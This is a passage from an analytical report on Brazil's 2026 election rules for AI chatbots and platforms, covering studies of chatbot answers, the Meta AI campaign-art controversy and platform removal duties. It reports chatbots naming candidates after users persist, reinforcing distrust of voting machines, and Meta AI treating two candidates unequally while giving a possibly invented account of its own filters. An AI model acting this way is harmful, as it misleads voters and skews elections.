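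This ban is wider than the deepfake ban in some ways. It includes still images, and nobody has to prove that the image was meant to influence votes. It protects men as well as women, but only if they are candidates, so a candidate's daughter or a journalist covering the race would have to rely on other laws. It also depends on the company in charge of the AI system to refuse the request, and there is no such company when somebody runs a freely available image generator on a home computer.

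The ban on violent advertising covers text, but the labelling rule probably does not. A 2021 law defines political violence against women as conduct intended to prevent, obstruct or restrict their political rights. A chatbot should therefore refuse to write an advertisement urging voters to send a candidate "back to the kitchen", but it may help a user criticise her budget. Requests between these extremes are harder to judge because the definition depends on intent, which a provider can only infer from the prompt.

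### Four questions a voter might type

The table applies § 1-C to four ordinary questions. The last column shows why refusing to answer is not always neutral.

| Question | Answer that probably breaks the rule | Answer that probably complies | Whom a refusal can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who should I vote for?" | A name or a shortlist | How to look up all the registered candidates | Candidates the voter already knows |
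| "Compare their tax plans" | A verdict on which plan is better | Each candidate's main proposals | A candidate with a vague or unpopular plan |
| "Which candidate matches my views?" | The closest match, or a list in order of closeness | Each candidate's position on the issues the voter named | Famous candidates whose policies few people know |
| "Who leads the polls?" | A suggestion to vote for the leader | Figures from a named and dated poll | Candidates who are far behind |

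Even a chatbot's careful comparison of tax plans can favour some candidates over others. One candidate may have published forty pages on tax and another two paragraphs. Equal space would make the shorter plan look more developed than it is, but giving the longer plan more space would look like favouritism. The chatbot must also decide whether to include minor candidates. Leaving them out helps the leading candidates, but few people will read to the end of a comparison that includes everyone.

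The word "rank" is unclear when applied to questions about polls. An answer that lists candidates in order of support is literally a ranking, but the polling company produced it and the chatbot only reports it. The court's aim of keeping algorithms out of voters' decisions does not require hiding published polls. Polls can still affect votes, for example when supporters of a candidate in third place switch to one of the top two.

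The rule conflicts most clearly with what users want when they ask a chatbot to match candidates to their views. Websites in several countries already offer this service, including Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, where voters respond to policy statements and then see how closely each party agrees with them. A Brazilian website could probably do the same if it used a fixed scoring formula and no AI, but a chatbot is not allowed to produce the same results. It can still set out the candidates' positions and leave the voter to compare them. This is manageable in a presidential race but much harder in a race for federal deputy, where a large state has hundreds of candidates.

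### What the tests found

ITS Rio, a technology research institute, repeatedly put election questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Claude in a study called Boca de IA. It checked the answers for rankings, poor sources and false information. The study began with the presidential race and the contests for governor in five states. The fourth round, published in early August, covered the contests for governor nationwide, and the chatbots ranked candidates in 90% of cases, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026).

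*IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026) treats all of these rankings as violations, which may be too strong. The fourth round came out before the official campaign opened on 16 August. § 1-C has no start date, but it protects "candidates" and belongs to an article on online election advertising, so a company could argue that it did not yet apply. The meaning of "ranking" also matters, because a list in order of poll results is very different from advice on whom to choose. Even so, the figure suggests that five months after the TSE adopted the rule, the companies had done little to adapt their chatbots to it.

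On 19 August, Nascimento (2026) argued in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that Brazil had the rule but still needed public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. ITS Rio had already published four rounds of such tests. A more serious gap was that studies lacked a shared set of questions and a shared definition of ranking, which makes their results hard to compare.

Two days later, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reported on research by Eko, a campaign group. Eko found that chatbots gave false information, suggested candidates and personalised answers to the user. Personalisation makes favouritism harder to detect, because two voters can ask the same question and receive different names without either knowing. The newspaper's own test found that the platforms behaved differently from one another.

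*Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) describes a more extensive study, reported in September, of 1,679 conversations containing 18,360 answers from Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Grok. The conversations averaged about eleven answers each, which matters because a chatbot may refuse at first and then choose a candidate when the user persists. *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) found this pattern. According to Panho's title, the tools may also influence voters' decisions, which is plausible, but counting answers can't show whether anyone followed the advice.

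The Brazilian Report also found that chatbots got most election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines, and that the TSE saw little reason to worry. InternetLab, a research centre that had asked the court for the chatbot rule, was more concerned, having found that AI tools' answers reinforced distrust of the electoral system, according to *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026). Such answers probably fall outside § 1-C. A lawyer could argue that they indirectly favour Jair Bolsonaro's son, because Bolsonaro spent years attacking the machines, but this would stretch the rule a long way.

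Just before the first round, the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a university and research institution, found that chatbots avoided telling people how to vote. But when an answer mentioned both leading candidates, Lula came first 98.7% of the time. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports the result and notes that it is not a sign of political preference. Lula comes first by ballot number, 13 against 22, and as the sitting president, while Flávio Bolsonaro comes first alphabetically. Any fixed order puts someone first, so the simplest solution would be to randomize it.

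FGV's finding seems to conflict with ITS Rio's 90% figure. The companies may have changed their chatbots between August and October, or the two teams may have counted different things. For example, a list that always starts with Lula counts as a ranking under a strict definition, even if it contains no recommendation.

### Meta AI and the presidential run-off

In the best-documented case of unequal treatment, users reported on 14 October, eleven days before the run-off, that Meta AI would make campaign art for Flávio Bolsonaro but not for Lula. Meta knew about the rule, since its election guide lists all four bans in § 1-C.

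*Meta promete mudança em sua IA após acusações de favorecimento a Flávio* (Prazeres and Toledo, 2026) describes a test by BBC News Brasil. Meta AI quickly made a logo with the name "Flávio" and the number 22, but refused to make one with "Lula" and 13. The result was the same when the journalists added the word "vote". Meta AI also refused to make a logo with "Bolsonaro" and 22.

When the journalists asked about the difference, Meta AI replied that an extra filter protected very famous people and that "Flávio" alone did not trigger it. This reply is weak evidence, because a chatbot can give a plausible explanation of how it works without having access to that information. But the refusal of "Bolsonaro" and 22 is consistent with the explanation.

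Meta announced the same day that it had temporarily barred its AI from recommending candidates or generating images of them, in order to comply with Brazil's electoral rules. It said it had extended the block to requests that used only a first name and a ballot number. *Meta AI apresenta resultados diferentes em pedidos com Lula e Flávio* (Figueiredo, 2026) found that a request for art with Flávio Bolsonaro's name had worked earlier but failed after the announcement. The next day, *Kassio se reúne com Meta para apurar suposto favorecimento da IA a* (Brasilino, 2026) noted that Meta still had not explained why the request had worked before.

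On 16 October, Meta blamed a loophole involving generic first names combined with ballot numbers for letting users generate images for Flávio Bolsonaro for a day longer than for Lula. It denied any political bias (Savarese, 2026, *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil after electoral court*). In a filing three days later, Meta told the TSE that it had taken additional steps to make Meta AI reject requests with the candidates' first names as well (Pontes, 2026, *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais*).

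Meta's own data later showed that, before the correction, Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. These figures appear in the summary of the decision in TSE's *Representação Nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), a suit that Lula's coalition brought over equal treatment. The summary does not name the candidates, but the journalists' tests leave little doubt that the 98.1% was for Lula and the 24.7% for Flávio Bolsonaro.

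Meta's explanation is plausible. "Flávio" is a common first name, whereas "Lula", when used as a name, almost always means the president. A company trying to help Flávio Bolsonaro would also have had little reason to block his surname. But the effect was unequal even if the cause was innocent, and Meta could have found the problem by trying both names before the campaign. The court held that finding deliberate favouritism would require strong proof, which it could not establish in such a fast proceeding.

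If campaign art counts as favouring a candidate, § 1-C bans it for both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, even on request. Meta AI's refusals to Lula's supporters would then be correct, and the art it made for Flávio Bolsonaro would be the violation. Meta's decision to block such art for both candidates is consistent with this reading. But the TSE ordered Meta only to apply identical criteria to the two candidates, and later found that it had complied in part. Making logos for both would also have satisfied that order, though perhaps not § 1-C.

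Other evidence against Meta AI was much weaker. On 19 October two campaign groups, Sleeping Giants Brasil and CTRL+Z, told the TSE that two people had asked the chatbot for a number between 1 and 25. One got 13 and the other got 22, the two candidates' ballot numbers. *Meta Ignores Brazilian Court Order to End Bolsonaro Favoritism* (Rosso, 2026) notes that the groups did not claim to have proved bias. If every number were equally likely, both people would get a candidate's number less than 1% of the time. But chatbots do not choose numbers evenly, two attempts are very few, and each candidate's number came up once.

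### Whether voters gain or lose

The best reason for the ban is that chatbots give their advice in private. Everyone can read a newspaper's endorsement of a candidate, and opponents can answer it. Boselli and colleagues point out that only the user sees a chatbot's personalised answer, and that people with little media literacy may trust it even when it is wrong. A few companies also supply most of the popular assistants, so a small bias in one assistant could reach millions of voters.

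Outsiders can exploit this too. Varon and colleagues describe a network that published thousands of false articles around Australia's May 2025 election to contaminate the material chatbots draw on. In tests, 16.6% of chatbot answers repeated the network's false narratives. Section 1-C would stop a chatbot from basing a recommendation on such material, but not from repeating it as fact.

The main drawback is that voters lose a convenient source of help, though this loss was probably modest in 2026. In a 2025 survey of 1,512 people by the research group Aláfia Lab, only 9.7% used AI tools as a source of information. This figure was 17.2% among people earning more than ten times the minimum wage and 7.9% among those earning no more than the minimum wage, so the people most affected are often those with good access to other sources. But the loss will grow as more people use chatbots, and voters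 with little time to study hundreds of candidates for deputy have the most to gain from a good chatbot.

§ 1-C also faces a constitutional objection. In ADI 4451, the case that Evandro Leitão's lawyers cited to defend satire, the STF also struck down a ban on radio and television stations broadcasting opinions for or against candidates. That ban was a law passed by Congress, whereas § 1-C is only a court resolution. The TSE could reply that broadcasters have their own opinions to express, while Meta and Google do not claim to have a view on who should govern Brazil. This reply addresses the companies' claim to free speech better than voters' claim to receive information.

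The vague ban on indirect favouring makes these drawbacks worse than they need to be. A company runs little legal risk if it refuses every political request, but if it tries to give a useful comparison, someone can always complain about the wording or order. Meta, for example, blocks all images of candidates, which also stops voters from making labelled cartoons that the other rules allow.

A better rule would ban unsolicited recommendations and unequal treatment, but let chatbots match candidates to a voter's views on request. Companies would have to include every candidate in the race, show the sources for each position and publish their method. Regulators would also need access to refusal rates during the campaign. Journalists found the gap in Meta AI with a few prompts in 2026, but only Meta had the data to measure it.

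## What platforms must remove and when they are liable

Resolution 23.610 requires platforms to remove some of the content their users post, and a platform that leaves such content up can share the liability for it. The duty to remove content arises in three ways.

| What triggers removal | Main provisions | When the platform must act |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders it | 9-D, § 5; 28, § 4 | Within the time the judge allows |
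| The resolution requires the platform to act by itself | 9-B, § 4; 9-D, § 2; 9-E; 28, §§ 4-A and 4-B | Usually "immediately", though it is unclear after what |
| Someone posts a copy of content that a court has already ordered down | 9-E, VI | Immediately, once the platform knows of the decision |

### The old rule and the STF's 2025 ruling

Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law of 2014, generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. This protected speech, because a platform that risked nothing by waiting for a judge had little reason to delete lawful posts. But victims had to go to court before the platform came under any legal pressure. Congress applied the same rule to boosted election posts in article 57-B, § 4 of Law 9.504, and in 2019 the TSE copied it into article 28, § 4 of its resolution.

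In June 2025 the STF held that article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. As Boselli and colleagues explain, a platform is now generally liable if it ignores a notice from the person concerned. It can still wait for a court order for complaints about attacks on someone's honour, such as defamation. The STF presumes that a platform knew a paid post was illegal because it approved the advertisement, so the platform escapes liability only by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. For the gravest crimes, such as terrorism, racism or an attempted coup, a platform is liable only for a systemic failure, not for missing a single post.

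The STF made an exception for election law, leaving electoral legislation and the TSE's resolutions in place, so the TSE did not have to adopt the new rules. But the exception does not settle what happens when the statute and the resolution conflict. A platform sued over a boosted post can cite article 57-B, § 4, which requires a court order, while the claimant can cite the parts of the resolution that don't require one. Boselli and colleagues argue that the STF's objections to article 19 apply equally to article 57-B, § 4. Their argument is reasonable, but a judge who accepted it would go further than the STF did.

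In May 2026 the federal government also updated its regulation of the Marco Civil. *Decreto nº 12.975* (2026) covers platforms' duties regarding third-party content and transparency about their duty of care.

### Orders from a court

Under article 9-D, § 5, a platform must obey an order to remove content or suspend a profile within the time the judge sets, or tell the court what is preventing it. Article 38, § 4 normally requires judges to allow at least 24 hours, which is how long Instagram had to take down Lindbergh Farias's football video. A judge can set a shorter deadline only in exceptional circumstances and must give reasons. The two-hour limit that Correio Braziliense reported comes from a separate resolution for the 2022 election. Since March 2026, a judge who suspends a profile must specify how long the suspension will last.

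Dias Toffoli told a seminar in the Dominican Republic in July that judges can remove fraudulent content on their own initiative, without waiting for a lawsuit, according to TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). Voters can alert them through Pardal, an app that sends complaints about irregular advertising to the regional electoral courts. MPCE's *Oficio Circular 041 2026* (2026), a letter from the state prosecution service of Ceará, reports that Pardal had various operating problems when it was first used nationally in 2016.

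Because removing a falsehood does not correct it for people who have already seen it, Article 9-D, § 3 lets a court require the platform to show them a correction. In Ordinance 463 of July 2026, the TSE (2026) asked platforms to compare how many people a correction reaches with the estimated reach of the original content.

### Duties without an order

Article 9-B, § 4 requires platforms to immediately remove content that breaks the labelling rules or the ban around voting day, either on their own initiative or by court order. It also mentions making a "communication service" unavailable, which presumably means taking a campaign's unlabelled chatbot offline, since Ordinance 463 lists suspending unidentified chatbots and avatars among platforms' duties.

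Article 9-D covers claims that are plainly false or seriously out of context and could damage the integrity of the electoral process, such as an invented change to the voting date. Once a platform detects such a claim or a user reports it, the platform must stop boosting it, stop paying its author and block access to it.

Article 9-E adds joint liability. During the election period, a platform is liable together with the author if it does not immediately take down content or accounts in seven "risk cases":

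- antidemocratic conduct and information;
- falsehoods that affect the integrity of the electoral process;
- serious threats of violence against electoral court staff, prosecutors or court buildings;
- hate speech;
- AI content that breaks the labelling rules or any of the resolution's bans;
- copies of content that an electoral court has already ordered down;
- political violence against women.

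The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral added the last two in 2026 and widened the fifth, which had covered only missing labels. Under joint liability, a victim can claim all the damages from the platform, which must then try to recover the author's share. This matters most when the author is anonymous or has no money. The liability is civil and administrative, but article 9-E sets no amounts.

Ordinary lies about a candidate are not on the list, so platforms can normally wait for a court order before acting on them. For example, a platform can wait if a user falsely writes, without using AI, that a candidate for governor took a bribe, but it must act immediately if the user posts a clone of the candidate's voice confessing to the bribe.

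For boosted posts, Article 28, § 4 makes the platform liable only after it disobeys a court order. Section 4-A, new in 2026, lists four exceptions that the platform must remove without an order: false or technically unsupported claims that discredit the voting system, incitement of crimes against the democratic state, posts that encourage the overthrow of the constitutional order, and political violence against women.

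Those exceptions don't include unlabelled AI content. If a campaign pays to boost an unlabelled AI video, article 9-E seems to require immediate removal, while article 28, § 4 lets the platform wait for a judge. Boselli and colleagues asked the TSE to state urgently which rule prevails. The text better supports waiting, because the TSE wrote a closed list of exceptions and Law 9.504 also requires a court order. But that result makes little sense, since the platform would have less responsibility for a video it was paid to promote than for one it only hosted. The STF's general rule, by contrast, is stricter about paid posts.

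### What "immediate" means

Boselli and colleagues point out that article 9-E does not specify which event triggers the duty to remove content immediately. It could be the post's publication, the moment the platform learns that the post is unlawful, a private notice or a court order.

Counting from publication would make platforms liable for posts they had no chance to see. Counting from a court order would fit the Marco Civil. The clause on copies also gives this reading some support, because it specifies that no new order is necessary, which would be odd to add if none of the risk cases needed an order. But under this reading, article 9-E would add little to the duty to obey judges, and article 9-B, § 4 expressly mentions removal on the platform's own initiative.

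The most workable reading is that a platform's time to act starts when it has enough information to recognise the breach, usually because somebody has reported it. Article 9-E, § 2 supports this by requiring platforms to give candidates and parties a dedicated reporting tool. Even so, a moderator who sees at once that a video has no label may need hours to establish that AI made it. Ordinance 463 set no time limit but calls for each company to estimate its own response times, so platforms partly define their own duty.

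### Copies of content already ordered down

A removed video often reappears on other accounts. Under article 9-E, VI, a platform that knows a court has ordered content removed must take down identical or "substantially equivalent" copies, including partial ones, without a new order. A judge can also notify other platforms, which must then look out for copies too.

The STF's 2025 ruling has a similar rule for offensive claims that a court has already judged, but it covers only identical copies. The TSE's broader wording is more useful against people who trim or mirror a video to evade detection, but it is also riskier for lawful speech. A fact-checker may show half of a fake in order to refute it, and a software filter may not distinguish the rebuttal from the fake. For this reason, André Mendonça refused to order automatic blocking of copies of the football video.

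If the original was unlawful only because it had no label, a properly labelled copy is lawful, even if the two are otherwise identical. Platforms should therefore check whether a copy repeats what made the original unlawful, but article 9-E does not include this test.

### Notice to the user and restoration

When a platform removes boosted content under one of the four exceptions, article 28, § 4-B requires it to tell the user why and to offer an internal appeal. Under § 4-C, the user can also ask a court to restore the post but must show that it was lawful. This is hard to do when, for instance, the user has to prove that a criticism of the voting machines has technical support.

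Boselli and colleagues welcome these as the first rules in election law on fair procedure in content moderation, but consider them too narrow. They read the new guarantees as covering only paid posts in the four categories, which leaves out users whose unpaid posts are removed. Ordinance 463 partly fills this gap by requiring platforms to describe in their plans how users can contest decisions in all seven risk cases of article 9-E, where most of the content is likely to be unpaid. But this gives users less than an express right to receive reasons would.

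### One unlabelled video, from complaint to appeal

Suppose a campaign for governor posts an unlabelled AI-made video of a collapsing bridge on Instagram in September. The video needs a label, but it isn't a deepfake because it shows no real or invented person.

A rival candidate who uses Instagram's reporting tool alerts the company directly, whereas a voter's complaint through Pardal goes to the regional court. On the most workable reading of "immediate", the duty to remove starts when Instagram itself is alerted. If Instagram recognises the video as AI-made, it must take it down. If it has doubts and waits, it risks joint liability should a court later find a breach.

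The rival can also file a representation. If the judge orders removal, Instagram must comply by the deadline and then remove other unlabelled copies without another order. TikTok doesn't have to remove such copies until it learns of the decision, so the rival should ask the judge to notify TikTok. The advertising rules don't cover copies that people send privately on WhatsApp.

The campaign's easiest option is to add a label and post the video again. If it insists that the bridge is real, it can appeal the order or, if there was no order, contest the removal through Instagram. It can also ask a court to restore the video, though Instagram could argue that § 4-C covers only boosted posts. A successful appeal may be of little use if the decision comes after the vote.

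### Fake and automated profiles

Article 38-A lets courts remove entire profiles. The profile must be demonstrably fake, unattributed or linked to somebody who does not exist outside the internet, and it must have been used repeatedly to commit electoral crimes or spread falsehoods that could harm the electoral process. An electoral court must already have recognised those claims as false. The profile's owner has a right to a full defence.

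Article 38-A does not ban bots as such, although Nunes Marques described it in his vote as banishing false and automated profiles. A court could not use it to remove the account of an AI-generated "voter" who only praises a candidate, because praise alone is neither a crime nor the spreading of a falsehood. Toffoli told the seminar that using bots to boost content was totally forbidden, even if the content was true. His remark concerns artificial amplification and does not remove the conditions for deleting a profile.

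Under § 2, platforms may delete a profile on their own initiative "only" if it is fake or automated. Ordinance 463 treats this power as optional. A company that chooses not to use it must justify the choice but does not break the resolution.

The word "only" conflicts with article 9-E, which requires platforms to make accounts unavailable in the risk cases without limiting this to fake ones. An example is a real person who repeatedly posts racist abuse under their own name. Boselli and colleagues suggest that "unavailability" and "suspension" may be temporary, while "removal" and "exclusion" are permanent. The platform could then suspend that person's account but not delete it. This is a sensible way to reconcile the articles, but the TSE did not define the terms.

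### The compliance plans

Article 125-B requires platforms to file a compliance plan that describes, for each duty, the measures they will take, indicators for measuring them, deadlines and expected results. In March, Boselli and colleagues pointed out that the article did not clearly require companies to publish their plans and seemed to exempt companies that do not sell political boosting.

Ordinance 463, which Nunes Marques signed as the TSE's president, largely closed both gaps. It covers social networks, messaging services with public channels or open groups, and generative AI tools, if the company's services have more than five million monthly users in Brazil. The TSE can ask smaller but influential services for a simpler plan. Email, closed video meetings, non-profit encyclopaedias and services that mainly offer edited or licensed content are exempt.

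A plan has a public part and a restricted part. Companies can restrict technical details that would reveal trade secrets or help people evade the rules, but they must publish a description of every measure and an overall indicator of its results. In exceptional cases, they can cite trade secrets, foreign law or technical impossibility to withhold information even from the TSE, whose president decides whether to accept the refusal. The results of tests on chatbots' safeguards always stay in the restricted part, so voters cannot learn from the plans how often a chatbot failed.

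The ordinance came out on 30 July and set a deadline of 16 August, the day the campaign opened. *Big techs apresentam medidas para combater fake news* (InfoMoney, 2026) reported on 3 August that companies were already presenting their measures. *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026), published on 3 September, reported that eleven platforms had filed documents, which mentioned AI labels and ways to avoid recommending how to vote. The article was an exclusive, so the public parts of the documents may not have been easy to find before then.

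MidiaNews' *TSE aperta fiscalização de big techs; tempo e equipe são gargalos* (2026) called the plans the TSE's first way to make the main platforms supply detailed data, but identified time and staff as bottlenecks. The ordinance adds to the delay by giving companies at least ten working days to respond when the TSE asks for clarification or changes. A question sent on 1 September did not need an answer until mid-September, less than three weeks before the first round.

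A company that files no plan is notified that it has five working days to comply. Meanwhile, the TSE publicly lists it as a defaulter, can demand the missing data directly and withholds the registration it needs to sell political boosting. Withholding registration does not affect a company that sells no political advertising. The ordinance sets no fine, though candidates, parties and prosecutors can sue over breaches.

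Any company that files its plan on time gets provisional registration, even if the plan is poor. The TSE can revoke the registration after reviewing the plan, and even an approved plan does not protect the company from liability. For example, the fine on Meta in November came from a lawsuit over equal treatment.

Jornal de Brasília's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria* (2026) reported that the final ordinance was looser than an earlier version and concentrated decisions in Nunes Marques, the TSE's president. The ordinance's text supports the second point, since the president alone rules on refusals, orders audits, approves or rejects plans and decides anything the ordinance leaves out. This is faster than convening seven justices, but it gives one person a lot of control over how strictly the TSE supervises the companies.

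### The July agreements and political advertising

The TSE also signed voluntary agreements in July with Meta, X, Telegram, TikTok, Kwai, LinkedIn and Google (Gusmão, *Eleições 2026*, 2026). The agreements provide for complaint channels, staff training and communication tools (O Dia, *TSE firma parcerias com plataformas digitais para as eleições de 2026*, 2026). According to the court's announcement, Nunes Marques wanted a clear division of responsibilities between the court and the companies (TSE, *Eleições 2026*, 2026).

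X's agreement with the TSE (2026) shows how little such an agreement can bind a company. X gave the court an email address for complaints and promised to process them within 24 hours. But X decides how to respond solely under its own rules, and acting on a complaint does not confirm that the user broke election law. The commitments are voluntary, X faces no penalty for failing to meet them, and either side can leave at any time. The agreement does not replace X's duties under the resolution, and court orders go through a separate channel.

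TikTok's agreement with the TSE includes an "election label" that sends users to an information centre. TikTok decides which posts get it. The label marks a post as election-related, so it does not meet the separate duty to disclose the use of AI.

According to the agreement with X, the company does not allow political boosting in Brazil. TikTok also bans political advertising, and Google stopped accepting it in Brazil in May 2024. Meta accepted it in 2026 through the declaration procedure on Facebook and Instagram. The boosting rules therefore mattered most for Meta, while those on unpaid posts mattered for every network.

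Boselli and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which TikTok's ban on political advertising failed to stop some political ads in the United States, and warn that a company could use such a ban to avoid the Brazilian rules. Under Ordinance 463, however, if a court finds paid election content on a platform that officially forbids it, the platform has the same duties as one that sells it, unless its plan documents earlier efforts to prevent such sales.

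### Whether platforms remove too much

Article 9-E gives platforms a reason to delete doubtful posts, because they may have to pay damages for leaving up an unlawful post but usually lose very little by removing a lawful one. The pressure is greatest just before the vote, when either mistake is hardest to correct. Boselli and colleagues warn that wrongful removal can distort an election just as disinformation can.

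Under the TSE's Ordinance 463, expected results are not quotas for removing content. Platforms must describe their safeguards for lawful posts and include the rate of false positives, meaning posts they wrongly flagged, among their indicators. These protections are useful, but a company that cannot measure the exact rate may use a qualitative indicator instead, and the protections do not change who is liable for which mistakes.

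Another objection is that private companies end up judging lawful speech. Deciding whether a claim is "seriously decontextualised" can require far more political judgement than checking for a missing label. Boselli and colleagues would require a court order before anyone removes criticism of candidates, in line with the STF's rule on attacks on honour. The resolution partly does this for profiles, because article 38-A relies on falsehoods that an electoral court has already recognised. But for posts about the electoral process, the platform has to decide first.

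X's agreement addresses the same problem from the company's side by having X act only under its own rules, so that it avoids declaring that a user broke election law. This protects the company more than the user, who loses the post either way. The TSE accepted these terms, and Ordinance 463 similarly leaves companies free to choose their technical methods. In exchange, the ordinance does not treat companies' own declarations as sufficient proof of compliance, and it allows technical audits.

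The ordinance does not settle what "immediate" means or how the overlapping rules for boosted posts fit together. Nunes Marques defended the amendments in general terms, saying they were not a package of threats and punishments, but that does not help a moderator decide whether to wait for a judge. The TSE could have set a deadline counted from a complete report, with a longer one for posts that need expert analysis.

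The companies have until 19 December 2026 to report how much content they removed on their own initiative, by category, and how many coordinated fake networks they broke up. A large total could mean that a platform enforced the rules well or that it deleted a lot of lawful speech. The false-positive rates would help distinguish the two, but the companies calculate those rates themselves. An independent sample of removed posts would be better evidence, particularly if it included how many users appealed and how many got their posts back before the vote.

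## Equal treatment of candidates by platforms

A platform that obeys every removal order can still affect an election by choosing which posts to show, and to whom. In October 2026 the TSE addressed this power by applying equal treatment (*isonomia*), the principle that candidates compete under the same conditions. It ordered Meta to apply the same rules to Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro in its feeds, advertising system and AI assistant. On 10 November it fined Meta R$7.5 million because the company's response had been late, incomplete and hard to verify.

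### From airtime to algorithms

Equal treatment in Brazilian election law allows unequal shares of airtime and public money. In the first round, Law 9.504 divides most of the free airtime among parties according to their seats in the Chamber of Deputies. The two candidates get equal airtime only in a run-off. Public campaign money also goes mainly to the larger parties. Candidates from small parties therefore start with less, though the same formula applies to everyone. The same law forbids radio and television stations from giving a candidate privileged treatment, and officials from using government resources in ways that upset equality between candidates.

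Anyone can time how much airtime a candidate received. Outsiders can't check a social network in the same way, because it selects different posts for every user and only the company can see all of those selections.

The TSE based its orders to Meta on article 9-D of Resolution 23.610. That article mainly concerns falsehoods about the election, but the TSE read it as a duty of care for the integrity of the whole electoral process. It reasoned that ranking systems influence which political information people receive, so they must be open to audit and supervision to protect voters' autonomy and candidates' equal opportunities.

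This reasoning is weakest where it derives a duty to treat candidates equally from a rule about false content. Showing a truthful video to too few people does not spread a false claim, and article 9-D does not mention equal distribution. The court has better support in a clause of the same article that requires platforms to assess their services' impact on electoral integrity in election years. Even so, Meta learned what the duty meant for its feeds only ten days before the run-off.

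A company could also object that broadcasters use scarce public frequencies under licence, whereas people choose whom to follow on Instagram. The rapporteur, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, answered a version of this objection in the final judgment. According to *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens* (Macia, 2026), he argued that the right to choose is not enough if voters cannot form their choice freely, especially where the systems that select information are opaque and hard to supervise.

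Bellizze also held that election law guarantees candidates the same rules and criteria, but not the same results or audience (Abrão, 2026, *TSE exige tratamento igualitário a Lula e Flávio nas redes da Meta*). If a platform reduces the reach of all spam, a campaign that posts more spam loses more reach but still receives equal treatment. A filter that blocks only one candidate's name, however, treats candidates unequally even if nobody planned it.

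### What Lula's coalition alleged

Lula's coalition, Brasil Pronto pra Mais, filed representation 0602746-69 against Facebook Serviços Online do Brasil, Meta's Brazilian subsidiary. It alleged that Meta was selectively restricting the reach of posts by the coalition and its political allies. It also accused the company of neglecting its duties over advertisements, fake profiles, AI labels and AI tools. As a first step, on 10 October, the court gave Meta 48 hours to show that it was treating the candidates equally, according to Meio News' *TSE dá 48h para Meta provar tratamento igual a Lula e Flávio* (2026).

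The coalition's most striking evidence was that some Instagram videos had more likes than views on 7 October. People normally have to see a video before they like it, so this shows that something was wrong with the count, but not that fewer people saw the videos. Meta blamed an error in counting views of Reels, Instagram's short videos, and told the court that the error had affected creators in more than 100 countries.

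Meta added that Lula's posts had kept an above-average reach. That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because public interest in both candidates was probably also well above average on 7 October, three days after the first round.

The evidence about advertising was stronger. Meta had temporarily blocked the campaign's ad account, but said this was an automated error and that it had restored the account in little more than an hour. The campaign's paid boosting also failed to run on 23 September and on 9 and 10 October. Whatever the cause of these failures, the campaign could measure its loss by comparing what it had bought with what Meta had delivered.

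The coalition also filed studies by Democracia em Xeque and Lupa on automated profiles and unlabelled AI content. A network of fake accounts can help one candidate even if the platform favours no one, because the platform may be bad at finding such networks. To show unequal treatment, the coalition needed evidence that Meta acted more slowly or leniently when the accounts helped Flávio Bolsonaro than when they helped other candidates.

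The complaint about Meta AI was probably added later, since users reported the difference only on 14 October. The TSE treated the suit as covering both the original filing and a second petition on new facts.

### The order of 15 October

Bellizze partly granted the coalition's request in an urgent order of 17 measures, which applied until the end of the run-off. Meta faced a fine of R$500,000 for each day it failed to comply. By the next evening, four of the seven justices had voted to uphold the order (Richter, 2026, *TSE tem maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos*). The final vote was unanimous (Borges, 2026, *TSE referenda liminar de Bellizze e manda Meta dar tratamento igualitário*).

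The table groups the measures by subject and gives the court's later verdict on each, as the TSE's summary of the judgment reports it.

| Subject | What Meta had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Stop reducing the distribution of political posts, hiding them from recommendations or searches, or adjusting their metrics, except where the rules allow it | Met in part; Meta relied on general statements that it treated candidates equally |
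| Reach | Keep only official profiles and their unpaid posts out of recommendations | Met |
| Ads | Lift the mistaken restrictions on the ad account of Lula's campaign | Met |
| Ads | Deliver the boosting that the campaign had bought but not received | Met |
| Ads | Have a person review restrictions on either campaign's ad account | Met in part |
| Ads | Suspend election ads from buyers with no right to place them | Met late |
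| Ads | Report on each suspended ad | Met in part; about a fifth of the records were incomplete |
| Voting day | Take down new AI content during the ban and stop boosting on time | Met in part; Meta did not prove that it had switched off the boosting |
| Profiles | Finish investigating 255 suspected fake profiles | Met late |
| Labels | Check the AI labelling of 1,204 posts | Met |
| Labels | Correct the tool that labels synthetic content | Met in part; Meta did not prove the correction |
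| Meta AI | Apply one standard to both candidates | Met in part |
| Complaints | Handle complaints from both sides equally | Met in part; Meta's report covered only the campaigns' channels and complaints from before the order |
| Information | Explain reach, delivery over time and Meta AI's filters | Met in part |
| Information | Supply information on third parties' accounts | Met late |
| Information | Report within 48 hours on the steps taken | Not met |

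Meta had 24 hours to finish investigating the 255 profiles and 48 hours to check the 1,204 posts. If its software restricted either campaign's ad account, a person had to review the decision within two hours. Such short deadlines are manageable for two presidential campaigns but would be much harder to meet in the first round, when tens of thousands of people stand for office.

The order gave Meta until 21 October to deliver the missing paid boosting, but Bellizze refused to make the company restore lost organic reach, the audience that posts get without payment. The distinction makes sense because a court can measure a shortfall in boosting against the campaign's contract, but nobody knows how many people an unpaid post should have reached. Extra distribution for Lula could also have created a new inequality.

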